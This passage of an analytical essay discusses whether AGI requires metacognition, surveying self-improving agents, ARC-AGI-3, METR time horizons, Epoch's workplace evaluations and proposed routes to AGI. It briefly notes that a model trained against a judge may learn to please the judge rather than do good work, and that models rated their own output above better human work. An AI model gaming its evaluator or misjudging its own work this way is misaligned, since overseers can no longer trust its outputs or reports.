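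That comparison supports letting an agent choose what to learn, at least in one game. It doesn't show whether letting the agent choose how to learn would also help, because Voyager applies the same method to every task. Liu and van der Schaar found few if any systems that revised their own learning methods, and they say their hypothesis still needs systematic tests.

Newer designs hand over more of these decisions. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a model to predict which practice problems would teach it the most. The method measures this by how much the results vary when the model attempts a problem several times. If each attempt scores 1 or 0 and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the variance is

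$$p(1-p) .$$

The variance is 0 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.09 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and a maximum of 0.25 if it succeeds half the time. A problem the model always or never solves gives the training program no contrast between good and bad attempts to learn from. After the attempts, the model earns a reward for having predicted the variance accurately. It is therefore practising a form of self-assessment, and the training program uses the result, although people still supply the learning method.

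*Hyperagents* (2026) comes closer to what Liu and van der Schaar proposed. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that writes improvements. It can edit both parts, so it can change how it generates later improvements as well as how it does its work. Researchers could test the proposal by running the same agent twice with equal computing power on subjects its designers had not prepared it for, once with the improving part frozen and once with it free to change. If the free version kept improving after the frozen one had levelled off, that would be good evidence for letting agents revise how they learn.

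There is also a case against the proposal, because an agent might choose very flexibly what to learn by using a procedure that never changes. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) describes how children manage their learning. They look longest at sequences of medium complexity, attend more to reliable teachers, and ask for help when they recognise that they don't know enough. But the paper also sketches how a fixed controller could support advanced kinds of learning, including learning from what others say and from imagined situations.

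Liu and van der Schaar could accept much of this. They count learning as intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions while it learns, regardless of who wrote the program. They also don't want people to give up all control, since an agent left to itself might get stuck in useless practice or acquire dangerous abilities. They prefer to divide the work between people and the agent, for example by having people set goals and limits within which the agent manages its own learning.

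### The argument that generality requires metacognition

The experiments show that current models are often poor at acting on self-assessment. Whether this prevents them from being generally intelligent is partly a philosophical question. One argument that it does goes like this:

1. A general system will meet tasks that its makers did not prepare it for.
2. To handle them, it must notice what it can't do, and then learn, change its method or ask for help.
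3. Noticing and steering in this way is metacognition.

If all three statements are true, a general system needs metacognition. Each is open to challenge.

#### How many unprepared tasks there will be

As developers broaden a model's training, fewer requests will be unlike anything in it. A system might then count as general because its developers had prepared it for almost everything, much as a very large phrase book can get a traveller through most conversations.

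*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to think that a system will always meet problems it wasn't prepared for. It describes problems it calls intractable, which calculation can't settle. In some, the pattern that a system learned changes over time. In others, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the choice involves values that can't be measured on a single scale. More training data wouldn't make these problems routine, because the data would be out of date or would contain no right answer.

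How much this reply proves depends on the definition of AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin's description includes learning to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built, so for them the first statement is true by definition. Under OpenAI's charter, whether it is true depends on what jobs require. Much paid work may be repetitive enough for a well-prepared system to do, but managing a company through a crisis probably isn't.

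The argument may hold even for familiar tasks. The models in the contract experiment failed half of the Python tasks they were offered, even though developers train them intensively for programming. Any system that makes mistakes has a reason to notice its limits. Better training reduces the number of mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot.

#### Succeeding without noticing

The second statement is easier to dispute. In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, while some leading models still guessed at more than half of the factual questions they couldn't answer correctly. The systems that solved the problems weren't always the ones that guessed so often, so this isn't direct proof that a single system can do both, though there is a simple reason why it could.

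Suppose a system has only one chance in a thousand of finding a proof on each attempt, and no idea whether any attempt has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n ,$$

which is over 99% for 5,000 attempts. A proof checker then picks out the correct proof. Without the checker, a mathematician would face 5,000 confident arguments, about five of them right. Persistence and a reliable test can replace self-knowledge completely, provided that attempts are cheap and failures do no harm. Natural selection worked in a similar way when it produced eyes and wings.

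Most work doesn't allow thousands of attempts with an automatic check on each. A doctor can't try 5,000 treatments on a patient and keep the one that worked. There is also no proof checker for a business plan, or for whether a report answers the question the client had in mind. Even in mathematics, the checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure the statement expresses the original problem.

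A system could also avoid having to notice its limits by treating every task as beyond them, asking a person about everything or checking each step ten times. This would be safe but wasteful, and a system that always asks a person hasn't taken over the work. Johnson and colleagues concede that much of human metacognition exists to save scarce mental effort, and that machines with plentiful computing power might sensibly use more of it. The exams suggest a limit to that concession, because the models ran out of tokens and lost points by using them on the wrong questions.

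So the second statement is false as a general rule. A system can handle tasks beyond its ability without detecting that they are, if something else filters out its failures or if it is practical to treat every task as one it might fail.

#### Where the noticing happens

The third statement doesn't specify which part of a system does the noticing. A harness could do some of it, for example by asking the model the same question ten times and calling a person if the answers disagree. An opponent of the argument can therefore say that AGI needs a capable model and a well-made harness, and that only the harness has to monitor anything.

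Designers can't write specific tests for tasks they didn't foresee, but they can build in general rules. Comparing repeated answers and dividing a budget equally both work on subjects the designer never considered. However, such rules use little information about the case at hand. In Al Nazi and Dipta's experiment, the equal split recovered much of the loss, but knowing how much of the budget each problem would need recovered a good deal more.

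Johnson and colleagues offer a reply that doesn't depend on harnesses. They distinguish strategies for dealing with a problem from strategies for managing those strategies. In one example, a leading heart specialist consults a much more junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. The specialist could follow the rule "trust your own judgement" or the equally sensible rule "trust whoever knows more", and learning a third rule wouldn't settle which to follow. The specialist needs metacognition to look for missing information, choose between conflicting strategies and reject a result that makes no sense. On this view, a system with more skills needs more metacognition because it has more strategies to choose between.

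This is a good argument that something has to choose, but it is less clear that choosing requires a separate level that monitors the first. A network trained on enough cases might go straight from the details of the patient to "call the colleague", without representing its own ignorance. Johnson and colleagues reply that ordinary training rewards a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them, so an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A model could learn when to call a colleague from cues that work in the training cases and fail elsewhere. That risk is real, and similar to what happened with the models that delegated numeric questions they were good at. But the reply is a claim about which systems are likely to work, and *Imagining and building wise machines* doesn't test it.

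AGI can be defined by results, regardless of mechanism. Legg and Hutter would accept an enormous look-up table as intelligent, even though it monitors nothing and some of its entries would be "ask for help". Nobody could build such a table, but it shows that general intelligence without metacognition isn't a contradiction.

A results-based definition can still require metacognitive behaviour, such as asking for help at the right time, if it includes tasks that a system can't complete without it. Morris and colleagues do roughly this when they judge systems by performance and include metacognitive tasks. Their definition therefore already requires metacognition if the term means the behaviour, but it leaves open whether a system must have a model of its own thinking.

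#### Which version of the conclusion holds up

The claim that general intelligence strictly requires metacognition fails. It depends too much on how AGI is defined, and a system with enough attempts and a reliable checker can accomplish a great deal without metacognition. The claim is even weaker for the language model alone, because the rest of the system can supply some of the monitoring and control.

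Metacognition, somewhere in the system, seems necessary in practice for reliability without supervision when the system makes mistakes that matter and no outside check catches them in time. Suppose an agent spends a month running a company's purchasing, with nobody reviewing its decisions and no quick test of whether each one was good. Some of its decisions will be wrong and costly to undo. Unless something in the system picks out the doubtful decisions, it can only treat them all alike, and either go ahead with the bad ones or constantly interrupt people about the good ones. A definition of AGI that requires "highly autonomous" systems, as OpenAI's does, therefore probably requires metacognition too.

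This version could be wrong. A system that made few enough mistakes for the total harm to be acceptable would be reliable even if it never detected one, just as a pocket calculator is reliable without checking its answers. Developers might build such a system by improving its skill at the task without improving its self-assessment. Researchers could test this by looking for agents that do long, unsupervised work reliably but are bad at predicting which parts of it will fail.

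## Tests taken as signs of progress

People who argue about how close AI is to AGI often cite measurements of how well systems learn unfamiliar games, how long a software task they can finish, and how good their work looks to an employer. The same model can do very well on one of these and very badly on another. In results published less than three weeks apart in late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the games but did not meet the employer's standard on any task.

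### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is the third benchmark in the series that began with Chollet's visual puzzles. In the first two, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third replaces the puzzles with 135 small games.

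A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and players need only the knowledge that Chollet lists as inborn. The first level of each game works as a tutorial, and later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains how the designers tried to rule out easy wins. They aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries. They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both with half the code that two separate programs would need. Only 25 of the games are public. The private ones are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less.

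#### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a system takes to finish a level it has never seen. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions and the system needs $a$, the system's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2 ,$$

up to a maximum of 115%. (The foundation's printed formula squares the maximum too, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%.) A system that needs as many actions as the person scores 100%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Without the squaring, twice as many actions would earn 50%, which the designers thought too generous. The 1% case is only an illustration, because testers stop a run at five times the human number, where the score would be 4%.

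Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that finishes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as a human, gets 25% of 6/15, or 10%, for that game. No game can contribute more than 100%, and the total is the average over all games.

At first, $h$ came from the second-best human player on each level, but it now comes from the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one game, an early choice that the player had no way of judging could rule out the shortest solution, so a single lucky player might set a standard that skill alone couldn't meet. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level wouldn't spoil an otherwise excellent result. Together the two changes raised scores by only about half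 a percentage point.

The human standard is still higher than it sounds, because the median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people from a panel of about ten finished each one. Its records for the 25 public games show that people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on this set, so a system that scores 100% does much better than an ordinary person on a first attempt.

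The comparison also counts only the moves a system makes, even if it considers thousands of others internally. That is defensible if the aim is to measure how much experience a learner needs, as it is for Chollet, but a system called "efficient" in this sense may still use a lot of computing power.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

At release, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. The table gives some later scores on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. In the foundation's standard harness, the model has to decide what to write down for later turns. A provider's harness uses the provider's own features to keep track of a long session.

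| Model | When | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | mid-2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The step to 30.2% was the first large one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited the increase to better reasoning and saw Opus 5 translate games into algebra, which no earlier model had done.

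GPT-6 Astra went further in the same direction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps of a plan remained. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, these included a route finder, a model of the patrols and a script that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. The script is the most relevant to metacognition, because a player who never makes that comparison can't discover that they have misunderstood the game.

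In its provider's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

#### A prediction that failed

Before the launch, the foundation's researchers expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. They thought that even a system that could finish a game might have to explore far more than a person would. Systems that search by brute force still do. But ARC Prize now reports that leading models show something closer to an all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood a game's mechanics usually needs about as many actions as a person does.

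The obstacle for models was working out what the game was about, rather than the feature meant to make the benchmark hard. Once they understood the game, they also played it efficiently.

Another of the foundation's predictions has held up better. In its launch report, it expected the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up in the companies' own products, as chain-of-thought reasoning already had. Any OpenAI customer can now switch on settings that keep a model's earlier reasoning and summarise a long history.

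#### Why its makers don't call the result AGI

By ARC Prize's definition, an AGI could learn every skill that people can, just as efficiently. Astra now learns these games at least as efficiently as people do, but the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most real-world situations. The foundation also says it warned at the launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI.

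This is consistent with what the same organisation wrote when it published its human results earlier in the year, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt," though it may look like moving the goalposts. If AGI means being able to learn anything a person can learn, then failing at one learnable game shows that a system isn't AGI, while succeeding at 55 of them shows only that it can learn those and probably others like them. The foundation can fairly be criticised for the tone of the earlier statement, which suggested that the gap in these games was a good measure of how far AI systems are from AGI.

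#### The December 2026 results

The foundation also runs an annual competition, with different rules from its tests of commercial models. Entrants must publish their code, and their systems run without internet access, so they can't use models such as GPT or Claude. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results announced on 4 December. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of static puzzles, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, against 24% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. On ARC-AGI-3, the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that track went unclaimed.

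*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one competition entrant's agents, which are built on a freely available model with 176 billion parameters, compressed so that it and many parallel sessions fit on very limited hardware. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then saves the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out in files it can reread later. The agents are not trained on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours. Frieder attributes this score to many design choices together rather than to any one of them.

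### How long a task an agent can finish

Games are very different from paid work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed a measure called the time horizon that uses tasks closer to paid work, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

The researchers first measured each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. They timed people with relevant experience attempting the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The tasks range from picking out the one shell script in a list of four files, which takes about three seconds, to rewriting a slow financial program to run on a graphics chip, which takes about eight hours.

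AI agents then attempted the same 170 tasks. An agent usually succeeds at the short ones and fails at the long ones, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k} .$$

Here $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply the chance falls. When $t = h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

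An imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and $k = 0.86$ would complete about 77% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 23% of those that take four hours. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, would be only 12 minutes. Someone who needed it to succeed 99% of the time would have to restrict it to tasks of about 17 seconds, if the curve held for tasks that short, which is doubtful. An agent with a long 50% horizon can therefore still fail many short tasks, and those failures make self-monitoring useful.

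The measure became famous because the longest 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about 4.3 months. At that rate, the horizon grows nearly 50-fold in two years, compared with about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months.

#### Why the longest estimates are unreliable

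In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR considers estimates above about 16 hours unreliable because so few of its tasks are long enough to test them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set take a person eight hours or more, and for some of the longest, METR estimated the human time without anyone completing the task.

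To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the researchers need many tasks both shorter and longer than that. If the agent completes almost everything, the estimate depends on a few failures, and one more success or failure can shift it by hours. A model much better than Opus 4.6 would finish nearly the whole set, and the researchers could hardly tell from the test whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200.

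The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and an agent may finish a 14-hour task in a fraction of that time. They also depend on who the person is. In a small comparison on real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. People doing the timed tasks start with little background, as the contractors did, so an agent with a horizon of several hours might replace less than an hour of work by someone who knows the code well.

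The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can usually check the result. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, though they improved on those at a similar rate. The trend shows fast, sustained progress on well-specified technical work. It doesn't cover work for a customer who keeps changing their mind, or a project that depends on what somebody said last month.

### Work judged by an employer's standard

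In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

Those two models are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so someone choosing between them on the index alone would not have expected a 17-point difference. But that difference comes from one small organisation with one kind of work, and another employer's tasks might reverse the order.

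A report that reaches 82% of the standard isn't necessarily 82% as useful as one that meets it, because an editor may have to redo the analysis to find the errors. On the other hand, the standard for an employee is high, and two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. An employer who would otherwise pay a contractor for that work could use the models instead.

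The weaknesses Epoch found in research tasks are more informative than the averages. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Much of this sounds like poor metacognition. A model that relies on its first attempt fails to look for something better, and one that rates its own work above a superior version fails to judge that work accurately. The second weakness could be especially serious for an agent that works alone, because asking it to improve its work will achieve little if it already rates the work as the best available. Some of these failures might have another cause, however. A model that lacks information about what makes a finding important to Epoch's readers would choose badly even with an accurate estimate of its own ability.

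### How much of a score belongs to the harness

ARC-AGI-3 has produced unusually clear evidence that the software around a model, called a harness, matters, because testers have run the same models on the same games with different harnesses.

The foundation originally held that official scores should involve no special harness, since a future AGI shouldn't need help with each new task. Its own early experiment seemed to support this. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness while looking at three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one of the other games, but in another game the model scored zero with or without it. The foundation concluded that scores with a specially engineered harness reflect how well its designers anticipated a game, and are weak evidence of the model's ability to handle new ones.

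In July 2026, OpenAI raised a different complaint. The official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its earlier moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material that the official harness would delete. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the harder private games, where Sol's official score was 7.8%. If the settings had raised that score by the same factor, it would have reached about 22%, still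 behind Opus 5.

Chollet's reply to OpenAI set out a sensible rule. Testers may not use a harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but they may use a general setting that was not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and is available to every customer, as long as they report it along with the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

#### Testing the claim

For models released around the same time, the harness can change a score as much as the model does. Switching from the standard harness to the provider's added 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, taking Argon from a weak score to a nearly perfect one. In the standard harness, Argon trailed the leader, Fable 5.2, by 31 points.

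Over a longer period, most of the improvement must come from the models, since the top score in the standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December. A good harness also doesn't make up for a model's inability to work out the games. With its reasoning retained, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public set, while Astra scored 99.9% on the private set with similar help. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in its provider's harness.

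The human testers had no scratch pad, but nobody erased their thoughts between moves, so the provider's harness seems to give the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness also tests whether a model can judge what its later self will need and write that down, which is close to a judgement of learning. Astra's drop from 99.9% to 62.7% may mean that it is only moderately good at this. If so, the lower score is informative too, but it measures how well the model manages a handicap that people don't have.

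### When a benchmark falls

All three ARC-AGI benchmarks began as tasks that people could do and machines couldn't. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on the first. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. On ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the best competition entry that year reached 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best entry the next year reached 91%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months.

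Choosing tasks that machines fail is a good way to find out what they currently lack, but it doesn't help much in predicting how they will eventually succeed. A system might become more general and solve these tasks along with many others. Or its developers might train it on that kind of task, which would raise its score but improve little else.

There is some evidence of the second for the older puzzles. ARC tasks encode colours as numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code in its reasoning ("Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)"), although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. The foundation takes this as a strong sign that the training data included a lot of ARC material. It also points out that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, until hardly anything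 in the private test is new. A result from the 2026 competition fits this worry. Faisal reports that a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That beats the previous year's winner, although such a small, specialised model is clearly not generally intelligent.

The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is more mixed. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 had improved much less on those games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games.

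Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, answered that a single bad game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. The Decoder adds that Ning later acknowledged broader but smaller gains on Witness. Kamradt seems right that one game proves little. The smaller overall gain on Witness is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that part of the jump to 30.2% was specific to the benchmark. It is unclear whether the same is true of Astra's much larger jump. The private games differ from the public ones by design, and training on imitations alone seems unlikely to get a model through nearly all of them.

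GPT-6.2 Astra aced the games and then fell short on every piece of real work in Epoch's study, but this doesn't settle whether it has general intelligence. Most of the people who played ARC-AGI-3 in a San Francisco testing centre would also have failed to meet a research group's standard for its staff. That wouldn't show that they lacked general intelligence, because they could have learned the job with some months and a patient manager. A more telling comparison would be to give a model and an untrained person the same job and the same feedback, and see how each was doing after those months. The games measure learning over minutes, and METR's and Epoch's tasks mostly measure what a system can already do when it starts, so none of them measures how well it learns a job over months.

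The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It is meant to test what the foundation calls the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. Current models will presumably do badly on it, since a good successor should be hard for them. The first high score will be stronger evidence of progress if it comes from a model whose training ended before the format was public.

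## Proposed routes from current systems to AGI

Researchers who think current systems fall short of AGI disagree about what is missing. Most proposals follow one of five routes, each of which depends on a premise that could be false.

| Route | What current systems lack | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | enough training | larger training runs and more reinforcement learning |
| Continual learning | memory and skills that last | updates to the weights, or much better notes |
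| Experience and world models | contact with the consequences of their actions | learning by acting, or a model that predicts what actions do |
| Hybrid systems | exact rules they can reuse | networks combined with programs or logic |
| Automated research | perhaps something nobody has thought of | AI that finds it |

### Larger training runs and more reinforcement learning

Developers can predict fairly well what a larger pre-training run will achieve, though only in one narrow sense. They can forecast the loss, which is the average of the penalty $-\ln p$ over text the model hasn't seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and found that the loss roughly followed a formula, or scaling law:

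$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}} .$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error added by having too small a model, and the third is the error added by having too little text. The 1.69 would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became, because the next word can't always be predicted from the text before it. The computation needed is roughly proportional to $N \times D$.

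The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes 100 times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the actual next token then rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. Another hundredfold increase in computation raises it to 17.3%, and the formula's limit is 18.5%.

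The formula is a poor guide to where progress would end. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024, they estimated that loss could not fall below about 1.82, which is slightly above the loss the original formula predicts for the first enlarged run. A small fall in loss can also accompany a large gain in ability, because most tokens are either easy or unpredictable, and few depend on skills such as getting a calculation right.

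*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss figures alongside OpenAI's, and both show loss still falling over successive models. Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper that made scaling laws well known, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not account for what reinforcement learning adds.

#### Limits on text, money and rewards

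The second hundredfold increase would need 140 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. A third such increase would need far more than that. Developers can repeat text or have models write more of it, but neither is as good as having unlimited new human writing.

Money may also run out. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites an estimate that computation has grown three- to fourfold a year, and argues that growth at this rate would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. It also predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending and could no longer grow so cheaply. By October 2026, however, Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

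Reinforcement learning is also limited by how little information a pass-or-fail reward provides. In pre-training, the model learns from every token, but a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may run to many thousands of tokens. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the reward provides just 0.08 bits on average, because the result is usually a predictable failure. Long, difficult tasks therefore take the most computation to learn from. Where no program can check the result, as with a business plan, developers need another model or a person to judge it, and the model being trained may learn to produce work that the judge rates highly instead of good work.

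The premise most open to doubt is that skill at checkable tasks will spread to other tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. The smooth fall in loss does not refute his claim about generalisation, because loss measures how well a model predicts text similar to its training text.

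#### Whether scaling supplies self-knowledge

More training of the same kind won't necessarily improve metacognition, but a different reward might. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and making each wrong answer cost

$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

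points. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs three points. A model with an 80% chance of being right should expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one with a 70% chance should expect to lose 0.2. The best policy is to answer only above 75% confidence, which is metacognitive control. Developers can add this to the existing recipe without a new kind of system, but it still needs questions with known answers.

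### Continual learning and lasting memory

One proposed route is to build systems that remember and learn as they work. People who favour it think a system can't do most jobs until it can learn them on the job. Even a perfectly trained model couldn't know what a customer said this morning. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed long-term memory among the abilities that current systems lack.

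#### Why new training damages old skills

The difficulty can appear even in a network with two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its first input by $a$ and its second by $b$, then adds the results. Its old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. If both weights start at zero, training settles on $a = 1$ and $b = 1$.

The network's new task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second input is 0, so $b$ has no effect on the error, and training changes only $a$, to 3. The network now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. It could do both tasks with $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, but the new training did not change $b$ because the old example was absent.

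One remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that matter for old skills. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, minimise

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2 ,$$

where $F_i$ estimates how much the old skill depends on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect it. In the small network, this would hold $a$ somewhere between 1 and 3, and both answers would be slightly wrong. Mixing the old example in with the new one works better here, since training then finds 3 and −1. Developers do something similar when they update a model, but it would be expensive to do for every customer every evening. Each customer would also need separate weights, or what one company taught the model might reach another.

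Besides forgetting old tasks, networks trained continually can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of image tasks. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals largely prevented the decline.

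#### Notes compared with learning

Changing a model's weights to teach it something new can damage its other skills. Most systems in 2026 avoid this problem by leaving the weights alone and relying on long contexts and saved notes. Users can also read, correct or delete the notes, which is another advantage over changing the weights.

Notes work well for facts, such as which supplier delivers late, but less well for skills. A new editor can write down every rule they learn and still be slower and less reliable than someone who has edited for a year. The system also has to find the right note, which is hard if nothing in the current task resembles the note's wording.

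Some experimental systems change their weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write its own study material and train on it. They used reinforcement learning to reward the material that most improved the model's later answers. With this method, the model answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

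This route depends on AGI needing such updates, which is uncertain. The settings that preserved a model's reasoning greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, so better notes may achieve more than critics expected. But those sessions were short compared with a year in a job, and the games didn't require the kind of judgement that develops with practice.

Both versions depend heavily on metacognition. A system that learns continually must decide which experiences to keep and which of its conclusions were right. If it trains on wrong conclusions that it is confident in, it will make the same mistakes more often. People could make these decisions, but then the system would need human supervision for everything it learned.

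### Learning from interaction and world models

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human data can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that the most useful text is running out. They propose agents that act over months or years and learn from what happens. They argue that rewards should come from the effects of the agents' actions rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

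Their best evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games by playing itself 44 million times in nine hours. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Those examples also show the weakness of the argument. A computer can play a chess game in an instant, and the result is always clear. An assistant that tries to improve somebody's health gets one ambiguous result after a year, which may have been due to the weather or a new job. If learning from experience needs millions of attempts, it will work only where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn models of the world that let them plan with less trial and error, so their proposal depends on those models being good.

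#### Predicting consequences

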